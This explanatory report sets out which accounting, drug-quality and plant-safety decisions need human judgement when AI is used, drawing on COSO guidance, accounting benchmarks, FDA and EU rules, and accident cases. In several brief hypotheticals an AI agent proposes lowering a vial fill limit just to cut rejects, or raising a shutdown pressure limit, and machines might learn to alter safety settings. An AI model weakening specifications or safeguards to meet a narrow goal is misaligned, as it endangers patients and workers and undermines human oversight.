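COSO is the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a joint initiative of five accounting and finance associations. Many US-listed companies use its 2013 framework to assess their controls under Sarbanes-Oxley. COSO's February 2026 guidance applies that framework to generative AI. The guidance is not law, and COSO states that it is not legal or accounting advice. Its cases are illustrations and include no data on how many errors the controls prevent.

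COSO sorts uses of AI into eight types by what the system does, because a control that suits a system that reads invoices may be useless for one that makes forecasts.

| Type of capability | Example at the invented plant | A control that COSO suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting data | Reading prices from invoices | A person reviews fields with low confidence scores |
| Transforming data | Converting boxes into pieces | Staff reconcile the data before and after |
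| Processing transactions | Matching and posting invoices | Staff periodically repeat reconciliations by hand |
| Carrying out multi-step tasks | Assembling the month-end accounts | Staff simulate changes before they go live |
| Judgement and forecasting | Estimating how much stock will expire | A qualified person reviews important outputs |
| Monitoring | Searching for duplicate suppliers | Two people approve changes to the detection rules |
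| Retrieving and summarising | Summarising supply contracts | The output cites its sources |
| Working with people by chat | Drafting a letter to a supplier | A person verifies text before it enters official records |

The central principle is that people should treat AI outputs as "claims requiring validation". Besides approval by a person, COSO lists testing on known cases, comparison with other models, monitoring for anomalies and independent review as ways to validate outputs, so a person need not approve each one. It says human checking should be proportionate to the risk.

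COSO describes an agent that posts an accounting entry only if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy. A person decides on all other entries and gets enough context to do so. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and staff then sample the results. These controls guard against what COSO calls "threshold creep". For example, a plant clerk with a long queue at month-end might lower the threshold a little to shorten it, then do the same the next month.

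The controls for agents that carry out tasks autonomously are less complete. COSO wants companies to document how they expect work to be routed, simulate changes and show users why the agent sent a task to a particular person. Its example is an agent that sent audit papers to a junior employee because someone had tagged expertise wrongly. These controls mostly concern who receives a task, but the plant's invoice agent can also move money, so it also needs the posting controls, restricted permissions and cumulative limits.

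### Evidence that a review took place

COSO distinguishes between relying on AI and using it. If a manager approves a posting after seeing only the AI's match, and the company counts that approval as a control, the company is relying on the AI. It should keep the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose its samples, and record how staff resolved exceptions. If an employee repeats the match for all or some of the items and documents the result, the company is only using the AI and may need less evidence about it.

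The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US-listed companies. In *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), which long predates generative AI, its staff warned auditors that a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that a manager's review is effective. Auditors have to consider what the reviewer examined, how large a difference would prompt an investigation and what happened afterwards. Under AS 2201, the PCAOB's binding standard on auditing internal control, auditors also cannot conclude that a control works just by asking employees about it. Both documents are addressed to auditors, but the audited companies have to supply the evidence.

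At the plant, useful evidence that someone reviewed a held invoice would include the discrepancy the clerk found, the documents she opened, whom she called, and why she paid or refused. A log showing 400 approvals in ten minutes would be evidence that nobody reviewed them. David Wood, a co-author of COSO's guidance, said in Accounting Today's *Humans* that he often sees people forget to check a model's output.

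### What studies of AI in accounting have found

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms and surveyed 277 accountants. Accountants who used AI finished the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and kept ledgers that were 12% more detailed, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. Choi and Xie acknowledge in their registration of *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024) that the firms had chosen to use AI and that better-run firms may have adopted it earlier, so the gains may not all be due to the AI. Accounts that are finished sooner and have more categories can still be wrong.

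They also ran a pilot experiment that assigned AI at random, which avoids self-selection. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economist's blog post, quotes their working paper as finding that participants with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those without it.

Human review may not catch the AI's errors. MIT Sloan reports that accountants tended to follow the AI even when it suggested diverging categories for an uncertain transaction. According to Stanford GSB, senior accountants stepped in when the AI's confidence dropped, but junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when it was flagged as uncertain. If the plant's threshold sends doubtful invoices to its least experienced clerk, many of the errors may remain.

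Benchmarks test AI working without an accountant. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 month-end tasks set at ten fictitious companies. Accounting experts wrote the tasks and an average of about 14 pass-or-fail criteria for each. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. Every model tried each task eight times, and none completed more than 2.6% of the tasks correctly on all eight attempts.

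These figures probably understate how well AI handles ordinary bookkeeping, because the team chose tasks on which three earlier models had scored poorly. They also left out tasks that require asking a colleague a question, which accountants do all the time. The errors are more informative than the scores. The leading models usually found the right documents and then reasoned badly about them. Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. At the plant, an agent might mistake a warehouse manager's email for the finance director's approval.

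Two sets of records can match and both be wrong. In another task, Muse Spark 1.1 reported that an account was in order because both sets of records showed a balance of zero. It missed $23,500 in fees that belonged in that account but that the company had recorded as an expense.

*Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in another branch of accounting. Taking the best of three attempts, models got every asset quantity and 97.8% of the amounts right, but the best model's average score was 77.43%. Most remaining errors came from choosing the wrong account or leaving out a line, so a clerk who checks only the amounts would miss them. *FinBalance* (2026) describes a model writing the correct entries but adding them up to a wrong balance sheet. Companies can avoid this error by using ordinary ledger software for the addition.

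Two companies that sell AI accounting products, DualEntry and Digits, have published their own tests. DualEntry gave 19 models 101 accounting tasks, and the best was 77.3% accurate, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. ERP News later reported accuracy above 90% for classifying transactions and writing journal entries, but much lower accuracy for the month-end close. Even 90% accuracy would leave 300 errors in the plant's 3,000 monthly invoices. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* claims that leading models classified 2,000 transactions better than outsourced accountants did. If independent researchers confirmed that result, it would be a reason not to have people recheck every simple classification.

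Errors can also build up from month to month. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes a 2025 test on a real software company's books. The strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month, but the models did worse over time. Those models are now old, but the remedy for newer ones is the same, which is to compare the ledger with bank statements and counted stock every month so that errors don't carry over into the next.

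### Decisions that rest on judgement

Some entries in the accounts are estimates that can't be checked against an invoice or delivery record. Accounting rules generally don't let a company value stock above what it expects to recover by selling it. Suppose the plant has 60,000 vials that expire in June and cost €4 each to make. The AI forecasts sales of 52,000, which would leave 8,000 vials to expire, so the plant would need to write down €32,000. But the sales manager has heard that a hospital group is about to switch to a competitor. If she is right, only 40,000 vials will sell and the write-down should be €80,000.

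A person should decide here, because the AI lacks a fact that changes the answer. If the sales manager's bonus depends on profit, she has a reason to keep quiet about the hospital group. The decision should go to someone in finance who asks her for the information but whose own bonus doesn't depend on profit. The forecast is still useful as a check on managers, who may prefer a smaller write-down. COSO recommends recording disagreements between reviewers and later comparing forecasts with actual results. Over time, this would show whether the managers' adjustments made the estimates better or worse.

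Estimates based on past patterns are least reliable when the pattern changes. In one of COSO's cases, an AI system recorded expected costs based on a supplier's billing history. When the supplier switched from monthly to quarterly invoices, the system stopped recording the monthly cost. Accountants noticed the error during their month-end comparison, but the accounts were late and needed a correction the following month.

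Warranty provisions, the money a company sets aside for future repairs, have the same weakness. The plant's medicines have no warranties, so this example uses an invented pump maker that sells 10,000 pumps a year. In the past, 2% failed under warranty, at €300 a repair, so the AI proposes a provision of €60,000. But the company changed the seal this year, and if 5% of the new pumps fail, repairs will cost €150,000. An engineer who knows about the seal should review the estimate before the finance department approves it. In future, the company should include design changes in the data it gives the AI.

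When a manufacturer chooses a supplier, software can compare prices and delivery records, but an accountable person has to decide how much extra to pay for one that is less likely to run out of stoppers. Once that person has signed a contract, software can place repeat orders within the agreed price and quantity. The buyer who negotiated the contract shouldn't be the only one to approve it, since they may have a personal interest in which supplier is chosen.

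Large capital purchases are rare and hard to reverse, so it makes sense for the board to authorize each one individually. Suppose a new filling line costs €12 million and the AI predicts savings of €2 million a year. The line would pay for itself in six years, but if it saves only €1.2 million a year, that would take ten. The directors need to see the assumptions behind each figure, not just a recommendation to buy. After they approve the purchase, the agent can pay the builder's instalments under the contract. If the builder asks for another €400,000, the request must go to someone with the authority to approve it.

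## Which quality decisions need a person's judgement?

A person should decide what happens to a batch when something has gone wrong with it, and should approve every change to a specification or a process. Tested machines can do most of the measuring and sorting. US drug rules divide the work roughly this way, and EU law also requires a named individual to certify each batch.

### From a measurement to a new specification

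A specification sets the limits a product or material must meet. For one medicine at the invented plant, each vial must hold between 5.0 and 5.3 ml. A scale reading that shows a vial holds 4.96 ml is a measurement. Software compares it with the limits and classifies the vial as underfilled. If 400 vials in a batch are short, someone has to choose a disposition for the batch. If short fills keep happening, the production manager may ask to lower the minimum to 4.9 ml, which would change the specification.

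Human judgement adds almost nothing when a scale is used to measure volume, because nobody can see a difference of 0.04 ml and engineers can check the scale against a reference weight at any time. It also adds almost nothing when an AI model estimates the volume from a photograph, provided someone regularly compares the model's estimates with the scale.

Classification is just as mechanical when the limit is a number. It is harder when the categories depend on appearance, such as whether a mark on the glass is a harmless scratch or a crack that could let bacteria in. Experts disagree about some marks, and a model trained on their labels reproduces the distinctions they made. Their judgement therefore matters most when they label the photographs. In the draft Annex 22, PIC/S asks manufacturers to verify the labels on test data, for example by having several experts check them independently.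 An inspector who judges the same marks at line speed is repeating that work under worse conditions.

Whether to release or reject a batch depends on facts that cameras and scales don't record. If a blocked needle caused the 400 short fills, the plant can throw those vials away and release the rest. If the liquid foamed because someone mixed it wrongly, even the vials with the right volume may contain the wrong dose. A person has to talk to the operators, read the maintenance log and decide whether the suspected cause explains everything that happened.

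A new specification affects every later batch and changes the standard people use to detect mistakes. If the minimum fill for a vial is lowered from 5.0 ml to 4.9 ml, a vial with 4.96 ml is no longer rejected, even if it doesn't give the patient a full dose. An AI agent with the goal of reducing rejects could propose the change for that reason alone. Whoever approves it has to know why the limit was set at 5.0 ml. Medicines authorities usually have to agree too, because the limit is part of the product's marketing authorisation.

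The decisions that most need a person's judgement are also the rarest. The plant measures and sorts 200,000 vials a week but releases only four batches, and it might change a specification a few times a year. If the quality unit spends four hours reviewing a batch of 50,000 vials, that comes to less than 0.3 seconds per vial.

Industry practice seems to follow the same pattern. *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025) reports that it is common for AI to recommend and people to decide in batch release and deviation handling. It also reports that deep learning systems detect defects in injectable medicines better than older cameras that follow programmed rules.

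### When a second look lets more defects through

Suppose 500 of the 100,000 vials in two of the plant's batches are defective. The camera's sensitivity is 98%, so it rejects 490 of them and misses 10. Its specificity, the share of good vials it accepts, is 97%, so it also rejects 3% of the 99,500 good vials, or 2,985. Only about one in seven of the 3,475 rejected vials is defective.

The production manager wants to recover the good vials, so he has inspectors recheck all 3,475 rejected ones. If they wrongly pass 5% of the 490 true defects, about 25 defective vials return to the batch. Human review then raises the number of defective vials that could reach patients from 10 to about 35, even though the inspectors correctly reject about 95% of the defects they see.

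Rechecking the rejects can't catch the 10 defective vials that the camera missed, because they are among the 96,525 it accepted. Looking for them there would be slow, since a random sample of 500 accepted vials has about a 5% chance of including at least one. Rechecking can save good vials, which may be worth doing in a shortage, but the plant shouldn't count it as a protection for patients.

The plant could require two inspectors to agree before a rejected vial goes back. If their mistakes were independent, about one extra defective vial would get through instead of 25. Their mistakes probably aren't independent, since a faint crack is hard for both inspectors to see.

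Inspectors would be more useful checking the vials that the camera classifies with low confidence. The draft Annex 22 suggests that a model with a very low confidence score might mark an item "undecided" instead of classifying it. Suppose the engineers add this third outcome. The camera now rejects 450 of the defective vials, accepts 4, and marks 46 of them and 2,600 good vials as undecided.

| Arrangement | Vials that people inspect | Defective vials that pass |
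|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 0 | 10 |
| People recheck all rejects and miss 5% of defects | 3,475 | about 35 |
| People inspect undecided vials and miss 5% of defects | 2,646 | about 6 |
| People inspect undecided vials and miss 20% of defects | 2,646 | about 13 |

A 5% miss rate may be optimistic, because the undecided vials are likely to be the hardest to judge and experiments with inspectors have often found higher rates. In this example, inspectors have to miss fewer than about 13% of the defects to do better than the camera alone. They also see only the vials the camera leaves undecided, so they can't catch a cracked vial that it gives a high score as a good one.

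### People and machines under US drug rules

eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978) is the online version of the binding US rules for finished drugs. Most of its text is almost fifty years old, but the FDA revised the passage on automated equipment in 2008.

Under 21 CFR 211.22, the quality unit must approve everything from ingredients and labels to finished products, as well as every procedure or specification that affects the product's identity, strength, quality or purity. Section 211.192 requires the unit to review and approve a batch's production records before the batch leaves the plant. If the records contain anything unexplained, the firm must investigate thoroughly and look at other batches that may have the same problem. AI can help with all of this, for example by finding similar deviations in old records, but the unit remains responsible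 for the approval.

The rules are less strict about measuring and other routine steps. Section 211.68 lets firms use computers and other automatic equipment if they check them under a written programme. How often they verify a computer's inputs and outputs depends on the system's complexity and reliability.

The same section requires a second person to check the weight when a worker weighs out an ingredient by hand. If automated equipment does the weighing, one person is enough, provided that person checks that the equipment did it properly. The same rule applies to adding ingredients to a batch, calculating the yield, cleaning major equipment and documenting significant production steps.

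The list of operations leaves out the master production record, which is the recipe for making a product. One person has to prepare and sign it, and a second has to independently check and sign it. The invented plant still needs both people if a language model drafts the recipe. The difference makes sense because an error in the recipe spoils every batch, not just one as a weighing error would.

The rules can require fewer people when a machine examines the labels. A firm that uses labels cut into single pieces can have electronic equipment examine every one. If it relies on people to examine labels that workers applied by hand, one person must inspect them all and a second must verify the result.

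### What happened at Purolea

In April 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter about AI-written specifications, procedures and production records to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic products, including one for shingles and one for genital herpes. According to the letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the firm told inspectors in October 2025 that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules, but nobody at the firm had made sure the agents' documents were accurate and met those rules.

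The inspectors also found that Purolea had sold drugs without process validation (evidence that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product that meets its specification). The firm replied that it hadn't known this was required because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

Even careful proofreading might not reveal that a draft leaves out a whole legal duty, if the reviewer only checks whether each sentence is right. To notice the omission, the reviewer has to know the rules already or work from a list that the AI didn't write. At the invented plant, whoever reviews a cleaning procedure written by the language model should compare it with the legal requirements and the plant's own cleaning tests.

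Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. If it starts again, the FDA wants an "authorized human representative" of the quality unit to clear the AI's output. The regulations refer only to a "unit", so the letter makes explicit that a person must do this, a question that did not arise in 1978. Read literally, the demand would cover not only finished documents but also an AI agent's answer to an employee who asks whether a test is necessary.

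The case is weak evidence of how the FDA would treat a competent manufacturer, because Purolea had many problems besides its use of AI. Inspectors saw insects, filth and leaves in the building, and the loading bay door opened straight onto the production area. The firm released products without testing them for harmful microbes. It accepted suppliers' test certificates without establishing that they were reliable, and it didn't properly test ingredients at risk of a kind of contamination that has killed people elsewhere. Its quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release. The FDA also considered the shingles and herpes products unapproved new drugs.

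Kalie Richardson, a lawyer whom Eglovitch (2026) interviewed for *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, thought Purolea's fault was that no one had reviewed its AI-drafted documents and no one at the firm knew enough to see what was wrong with them. She did not think the agency objected to drafting documents with AI. That seems right, since Purolea would have broken the same rule if a temporary worker had written the documents and nobody had checked them.

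### What the draft Annex 22 would add in Europe

The EU AI Act does not generally treat ordinary quality control as high-risk, so the GMP guidelines matter more for the plant's camera. The camera's model does not change during use and gives the same output for the same input, so the draft Annex 22 would allow it in critical applications, which it defines as those with "direct impact" on patients, product quality or data integrity.

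Romero-Obon and colleagues' idea of a human in the loop includes feedback from people that can be used to retrain a model. Under the draft annex, plant inspectors could still collect the camera's mistakes for retraining, but engineers would have to retrain the model separately and decide whether it needed new tests before it went back on the line. The review also says the annex "mandates" such things, although it is still a draft.

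The draft's rule that a model should do no worse than the process it replaces is harder to apply than it sounds, because a model can do well on average and still have a weakness. Suppose 50 of the 500 defective vials in the engineers' test had hairline cracks and the other 450 had more obvious faults. The plant's inspectors examined the same vials.

| Defect | Number of vials | Caught by inspectors | Caught by camera |
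|---|---|---|---|
| Hairline cracks | 50 | 46 (92%) | 41 (82%) |
| Other defects | 450 | 419 (93%) | 449 (almost 100%) |
| All defects | 500 | 465 (93%) | 490 (98%) |

The camera does better overall but worse on cracks, which may be the most dangerous defect because they can let bacteria into a sterile medicine. The draft calls for test results for subgroups, such as types of defect, with enough items in each to give a reliable figure. Fifty cracks may be too few, because with 41 caught, the camera's true sensitivity to cracks could be from about 69% to 90%. The plant could test the camera on more cracked vials, or keep it for the other defects and add a machine that tests vials for leaks.

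An expert in the process would have to set the pass marks, and the plant would have to approve them before testing starts, so that nobody can lower them after seeing the results. The plant would also have to review which features of the photographs led to the camera's decisions. A heat map might show that the camera was rejecting vials because of a lamp's reflection beside the crack, in which case the camera would fail as soon as someone moved the lamp.

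Under the draft, a company can test a model less if it monitors the people who check the output. In Pharmaceutical Online, Sachin Bhandari writes that the monitoring is harder than the testing, because most companies have more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently. Reducing the testing is a bad idea if the reviewers can't see the model's errors. A company could reasonably rely on inspectors to catch crooked stoppers that a poorly tested camera misses, but not cracks too fine to see.

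### Should generative AI stay out of critical uses?

Many companies object to the draft's advice against using generative AI in critical applications. At a meeting with the EMA in February 2026, industry associations asked for a more flexible approach that could allow language models in these applications if a robust risk assessment supported it. Their main argument is that the draft sorts models by how they work when it should consider the harm they could do. A language model that suggests which old deviation reports to read is less dangerous than a frozen classifier that decides whether a vial is sterile.

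Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, notes that people, like AI, don't give identical answers to identical questions. Drug makers deal with this by training people, testing whether they can do a task and checking their work. He proposes treating AI the same way, by qualifying a particular person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task. The company would have to reassess whenever the person, version or task changed. To qualify, reviewers would have to show that they can spot a made-up reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure.

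The comparison with people has limits, some of which Drapeau himself points out. A company that buys a language model usually can't tell whether its test cases were in the training data, so a good score may only show that the model had seen the answers. The model can give a plausible explanation of its output that doesn't describe how it got there. Its confidence in the next word doesn't indicate whether a statement is true, so an "undecided" output is unreliable. The supplier may also change the model without the drug maker noticing. A faulty update could affect every plant using the model at once, whereas a tired inspector's mistakes are confined to one shift.

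Drapeau doesn't report a trial of his scheme, so we don't know whether qualified reviewers would catch enough of a language model's errors to make the model safe for a critical use.

The EMA held a workshop on these questions on 30 June and 1 July 2026. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), the agency wanted evidence on guardrails, which are automatic checks and limits on a model. It asked experts whether guardrails reliably prevent or contain invented data and wrong recommendations, and how much human oversight a company using them would still need. It also asked whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

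EMA invited academics, regulators and industry experts to its workshop on Annex 22. But the *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned the presentations on all six topics to speakers from industry and professional associations, whose members mostly want more freedom to use AI. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in a closed session on the second day.

Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's group of GMP inspectors, had described the choice a month earlier in an interview with O'Connell (2026), *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*. He said the drafters had to decide whether the text could shift its focus from whether a model is deterministic to how it affects product quality and patient safety.

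They had not published an answer by early November 2026. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending the European Commission a final text. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027, slightly later than the agency had expected in February.

Whether the exclusion applies to the invented plant's language model depends largely on what "direct impact" means. The model drafts cleaning procedures, which affect product quality because a missing rinse could leave traces of one medicine in the next. If a person's approval were enough to make a use non-critical, companies could use a language model almost anywhere by adding a signature, and the exclusion would rule out very little. This weakens the argument the plant might make that the impact is only indirect because a member of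 the quality unit has to approve each draft.

A more defensible test is whether the reviewer can confirm that the output is right without relying on the model. If the model drafts a cleaning procedure, swab tests of the equipment can show whether it works. But if the model summarises 2,000 pages of batch records, the reviewer can't know what it left out without reading them. The FDA's letter allows AI-drafted procedures and specifications if the quality unit reviews them, but the plant also supplies European patients, so it would be wise to limit the model to drafts that reviewers can check independently until the final annex appears.

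### Certification by a Qualified Person

EU law makes one individual responsible for certifying each batch of a medicine. Directive 2001/83/EC, which applies through national laws, requires every holder of a manufacturing authorisation to have at least one Qualified Person with a suitable degree and practical experience. Under Article 51, this person must certify in a register that the manufacturer made and checked each batch in line with the law and the product's marketing authorisation. The directive covers medicines for people, but according to Mondaq, the veterinary rules that took effect in July 2026 also include certification by a Qualified Person.

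US rules make a quality control unit responsible for releasing batches, and the unit can divide the work among its members. In the EU, a Qualified Person can also rely on colleagues' checks but must personally certify each batch. National authorities can suspend a Qualified Person while they investigate a suspected failure to carry out their duties. Software can assemble the batch record, find missing entries and compare the results with the limits, but it can't serve as the Qualified Person or be held responsible for the decision to release a batch.

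The certifier's judgement matters most when the product meets its specification but something went wrong during production. Suppose a plant has to fill a batch within eight hours of mixing the solution, but a conveyor jams and it finishes twenty minutes late. All the test results are normal. Annex 16 of the EU guidelines, which covers certification, lets the Qualified Person certify a batch after an unexpected deviation like this if the plant has investigated the deviation and the batch meets the registered specifications.

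An AI system may find six earlier batches that ran a little over the eight-hour limit and had no problems. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that the current batch is safe. The limit may exist because bacteria multiply in the solution before the final filter, and the earlier batches may have started with fewer bacteria. The Qualified Person should ask a microbiologist whether the extra twenty minutes matter for this batch.

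### Who may accept a product that fails its specification

If the product itself fails its specification, section 211.165 of the US drug rules requires the firm to reject it, and neither the AI nor the quality unit can release it. The firm may reprocess the batch with the quality unit's approval, but the reprocessed batch must then meet the specification. If a model recommended releasing a batch at 4.96 ml on the grounds that the shortfall was harmless, nobody at the plant would have the authority to do so.

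Aerospace and car manufacturers sometimes accept parts that don't meet requirements, which engineers call nonconforming. The main quality standards are AS9100 for aerospace and IATF 16949 for cars. They bind suppliers through certification and customer contracts, not by law. The requirements below come from the 2016 editions, and the aerospace industry has been preparing a successor to AS9100.

| Industry | Who may accept a nonconforming product |
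|---|---|
| Medicines for the US market | Nobody. The firm must reject the product, or reprocess it until it meets the specification. |
| Aerospace (AS9100) | An authorised representative of the organisation responsible for the design, or someone to whom it has delegated the authority. The customer must also agree if the part departs from the contract. |
| Cars (IATF 16949) | The customer, who has to authorise the supplier to use the part as it is or to repair it. |

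Neither industry standard leaves the choice to the factory that made the part, because the factory often doesn't know what the part has to withstand. For example, if a machine shop drills a 6.2 mm hole in an aircraft bracket where the drawing allows at most 6.1 mm, its software might find thirty earlier brackets with the same fault, all of which the designers accepted. But those brackets may have held a reading lamp, while the new one holds a hydraulic pipe. The software can attach the earlier cases to the request, but an engineer who knows the loads has to decide.

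A customer can also give permission in advance. A car maker might accept up to 500 brackets with holes of up to 6.2 mm because it needs them to keep its assembly line running. The supplier's camera can then sort the brackets by itself, using a limit set by a person with the relevant knowledge. IATF 16949 requires the supplier to record the permission's quantity or expiry date, and the software should stop accepting brackets with oversized holes once either is reached.

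Permissions that customers keep renewing can become a new specification that nobody has properly assessed. If the supplier asks for permission for a fifth batch of 500, either its drill needs repair or the drawing is stricter than necessary. Software can count the requests and hold the next one, but the designers have to find out which is true and change the drawing if it is too strict.

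## Which safety decisions need a person, and which are safer without one?

Emergency stops and process shutdowns are safer without a person's approval, because the harm would usually happen before anyone could give it. People should make the slower decisions about what could go wrong, where to set the limits, whether to switch off a safeguard, who may work on the equipment, and when to restart it. EU and US rules largely follow this division, though many of them predate the use of AI in factories.

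### Why a stop doesn't wait for approval

A safety function is an action a machine or control system takes to prevent or reduce harm. At the invented plant, a laser scanner monitors the floor around the robot and stops the arm when a technician comes too close. Engineers calculate how far from the arm the scanner must detect people by multiplying a person's approach speed by the total stopping time, then adding an allowance for reach. The standard for this calculation, ISO 13855, assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second. If the scanner and the arm together need half a second, the technician covers 0.8 metres before the arm stops.

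If an operator had to confirm each stop and took a second and a half to do it, the technician would cover 3.2 metres before the robot stopped. The plant would need another 2.4 metres of empty floor around the robot, and her safety would depend on the operator never looking away.

Designers make protective devices stop the machine when they fail, because a needless stop loses a few minutes of production, whereas the technician could lose an arm if the machine doesn't stop when it should. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will require this of machine makers from 20 January 2027. If a component of a protective device is missing or fails, the moving parts must stop or be unable to start.

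Needless shutdowns of the solvent process are more expensive. If each one spoils €40,000 of half-made ingredient, the production manager may want an operator to confirm the pressure reading before the process shuts down. Engineers can confirm it faster by fitting three sensors and shutting the process down when any two read too high. One faulty sensor then can't cause a shutdown. If each sensor misses a dangerous pressure one time in 100, and they fail independently, at least two will miss it about three times in 10,000.

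People still need a way to stop a machine when they notice a danger that the sensors don't detect. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop on most machines, but only as a backup to other safeguards. Nobody should be able to override a stop while the danger lasts.

Stopping a process can itself be dangerous. If the shutdown of the solvent process cut all power, the stirrer would stop and the liquid could overheat in one spot. The shutdown should close the feed and leave the stirring and cooling on. An engineer has to work out beforehand which equipment must keep running.

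### The decisions that people keep

The main US rule on these decisions is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) process safety management standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, in force since 1992. It covers employers whose processes hold more than a set quantity of a listed dangerous chemical, or at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable liquid or gas, with some exceptions. The standard doesn't apply to the invented plant, which is in Europe, but would apply to a sister plant in New Jersey that ran the same process on that scale.

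The OSHA standard requires hazard analysis to be done by a team that knows engineering and operations, including at least one employee with experience of the particular process, and updated at least every five years. A language model could help by listing past accidents involving a solvent the process uses, but it can't replace the experienced employee, who may be the only one who knows that a valve sticks in cold weather. The team should write its own list of hazards before reading the model's, because the model's list may leave some out.

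The limits that trigger a shutdown come from this analysis. Suppose the solvent process shuts down at 6 bar, and AI software proposes raising the limit to 6.5 bar because most shutdowns in the past year turned out to be needless. Even if the software is right about the past year, the change could be dangerous. If the pressure rises by half a bar a minute when cooling fails, the shutdown would start a minute later, and a runaway reaction would speed up during that minute. The OSHA standard requires employers to have a written procedure for such changes that covers their technical basis, their effect on safety and who may authorise them.

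The Machinery Regulation is stricter about changes that a machine makes to itself. The manufacturer has to set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may alter settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. For example, a robot may learn a quicker path between two trays as long as it doesn't learn to ignore the scanner.

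Sometimes people have to bypass a safeguard, for example to replace a sensor while the process runs. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safeguards in the process industries, allows this only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures give enough protection in the meantime. The person who approves the bypass should not be under pressure to meet the production target. Software can then time the bypass and raise an alarm if it lasts too long.

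A permit to work is a document that allows named people to do a dangerous job at a set place and time. OSHA requires one for welding and other hot work on or near a covered process. In the EU, Directive 1999/92/EC, which applies through national laws, covers workplaces where explosive atmospheres may form. Where the employer's explosion protection document calls for permits, a person responsible for issuing them must do so before work starts. This is one of the few safety rules that explicitly require a person, which makes sense because the issuer can walk over and check that the welder is at the right pipe and that the pipe is empty.

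Under OSHA's rule on hazardous energy, 29 CFR 1910.147, a technician who works on a machine generally puts her own lock on its power supply. Only she may remove it, with a narrow exception for when she is absent. While the lock is on, software can't start a robot with her inside its cell, even if it detects no one there.

Under IEC 61511, a process that has shut down should stay in its safe state until someone resets it, unless the designers have specified otherwise. Under the Machinery Regulation, releasing the emergency stop button must not be enough to restart a machine. Restarting requires a deliberate human action, unless the machine is in automatic mode and restarting creates no hazard. A conveyor that pauses because a tray is full can therefore restart by itself, but a robot shouldn't restart by itself after someone has entered its cell, because the scanner may not detect a technician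 crouching behind the arm.

### A bypassed interlock at Bayer CropScience

These decisions aren't safe just because people make them. On the night of 28 August 2008, workers at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, were restarting a unit after a long shutdown. The company had replaced the unit's control system and a vessel called the residue treater. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, published its report in January 2011.

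The residue treater used hot solvent to break down leftover methomyl, an insecticide, in a reaction that gives off heat. Operators were supposed to fill the vessel with clean solvent and heat it to a minimum temperature before feeding in any methomyl, so that the methomyl would break down as it arrived instead of building up. A safety interlock was meant to block the feed until they had done both.

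The operators bypassed the interlock. Methomyl built up in the vessel and then reacted all at once. The pressure rose faster than the relief system could release it. Control room staff saw the pressure climbing and sent two workers to find out why. They were close to the vessel when it exploded. One died at the scene and the other 41 days later.

The Board named the bypass as a principal cause, but it also found failures in the decisions around it. The hazard analysis was not thorough. The company started the unit before finishing its pre-startup safety review, with equipment missing and valves in the wrong positions. It had not trained the operators properly on the new control system, and the control room had too little technical expertise. The Board also found that the heater had long had trouble reaching the minimum temperature, which had led operators to work around the interlock.

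A person made each of these decisions, so requiring a person to approve a bypass would not have been enough. The approver also needed to know what the interlock prevented and be free to delay the startup. AI might not have done better, because software trained on records of earlier startups might have learned to treat bypassing the interlock as a normal step.

Sending people towards a vessel to investigate rising pressure was also a bad idea. At the invented plant, the instructions should tell staff to leave the area and trigger the shutdown, then find the cause afterwards. The OSHA standard requires operating procedures to specify when an emergency shutdown is necessary and to make qualified operators responsible for it. This gives operators the authority to shut down early, but it doesn't require an automatic shutdown to wait for them.

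### Counting the layers of protection

A protection layer is one of several independent safeguards between a fault and an accident. Engineers use layer-of-protection analysis to estimate whether a process has enough layers. They multiply how often a fault occurs by the probability that each layer fails when needed.

Suppose AI software controls the cooling of the solvent process at the invented plant. About once in ten years it misreads a dirty temperature sensor and cuts the cooling too far. The operator should notice and restore it, but fails to one time in ten. The automatic shutdown fails one time in 100, and so does the relief valve, a spring-loaded valve that opens under pressure. The vessel would therefore burst about once in a million years:

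1/10 × 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000 a year

The calculation is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the operator judges the cooling from a screen where the same AI displays a normal status, he will be wrong whenever the AI is. His check then cannot be counted as a layer of protection, and the risk rises tenfold.

| Situation | Calculation | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|
| All layers are independent of the AI | 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
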